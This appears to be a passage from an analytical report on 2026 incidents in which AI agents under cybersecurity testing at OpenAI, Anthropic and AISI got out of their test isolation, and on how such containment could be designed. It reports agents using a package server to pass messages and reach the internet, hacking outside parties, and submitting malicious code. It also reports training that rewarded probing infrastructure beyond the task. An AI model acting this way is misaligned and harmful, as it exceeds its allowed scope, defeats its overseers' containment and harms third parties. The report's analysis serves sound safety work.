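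Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised to monitor test records continuously and check outside suppliers more strictly. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, also mentions organisational changes and a temporary halt in training.

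AISI ended its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its first alert. It says that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", so it is adding the detailed network controls its other evaluations already had, and monitoring that can block actions during a run. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

Others checked their own records. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that a first scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The October SC Media commentary proposes that testing contracts require records detailed enough to show, months later, whether a customer's runs used a faulty configuration.

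Also in October, Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, who owns a security company, hoped that such access would become standard. Jacob Krell, of the consultancy Suzu Labs, welcomed the step but objected that six people cannot audit a whole AI laboratory. Outside reviewers may find a wrong setting that the staff have overlooked, but with so few of them, much of the configuration will go unexamined.

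### Ordinary security failures

These events can be read as familiar security failures that reveal little about AI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) both stress the warnings that OpenAI missed. By 26 May, agents had already used the package server to leave messages and reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the server as a message board, and the staff decided not to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and made it unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the faults it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July.

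This reading fits Anthropic's incidents well. The models used basic methods, and a careful check of the network before the tests would probably have found the open connection. The reading also explains why AISI's internal systems stayed safe while strangers on the internet did not, since AISI had isolated its internal systems but left the route to the internet open.

It is less convincing for OpenAI. Despite the repairs, the agents were online again by 8 July, within about a day of the restart. A faster response in May or June might well have prevented the attack, but only by stopping the tests or removing the server. Blocking the known faults left others for the agents to find, just as the search broke another law after the physicists corrected their carbon model.

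Training may also have made the agents more likely to look for such faults. OpenAI found that one of the research model's training runs had sometimes rewarded agents for probing infrastructure outside their task, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. Testers of conventional software don't usually have to consider whether it has learned to look for gaps in the test environment.

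### Whether any list could have held

The opposing reading is that isolation was never going to be enough, because nobody had written an enforceable list of permitted actions, like the list of legal moves in chess. OpenAI gave its agents a general-purpose computer and tried to limit where the computer's network traffic could go. OpenAI's instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness, but the computer did not enforce this. Anthropic's prompt described the network as closed when it was not, and AISI gave agents access to the whole internet.

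The claim is correct about what the testers wrote, but too strong about what they could have written. An ExploitGym task needs a target program and some tools. A tester could install both in advance on a computer with no network connection and copy out only the answer at the end. The agent could still run any command on that computer, but it would have no package server to exploit and no other agents to contact. OpenAI moved in this direction after the attack by initially denying the affected environment all outbound network access.

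Such a test takes more work to prepare and is less realistic, since real attackers look things up online. An agent that needs the internet for its work has to be limited in some other way, and a list of approved websites may not be enough. One of AISI's agents submitted malicious code to a stranger's project on the same website where the agents could download tools. A tester would have to allow downloads from the site but block posts to it. That rule would have stopped the submission, although even a download request sends the site an address that the agent chose.
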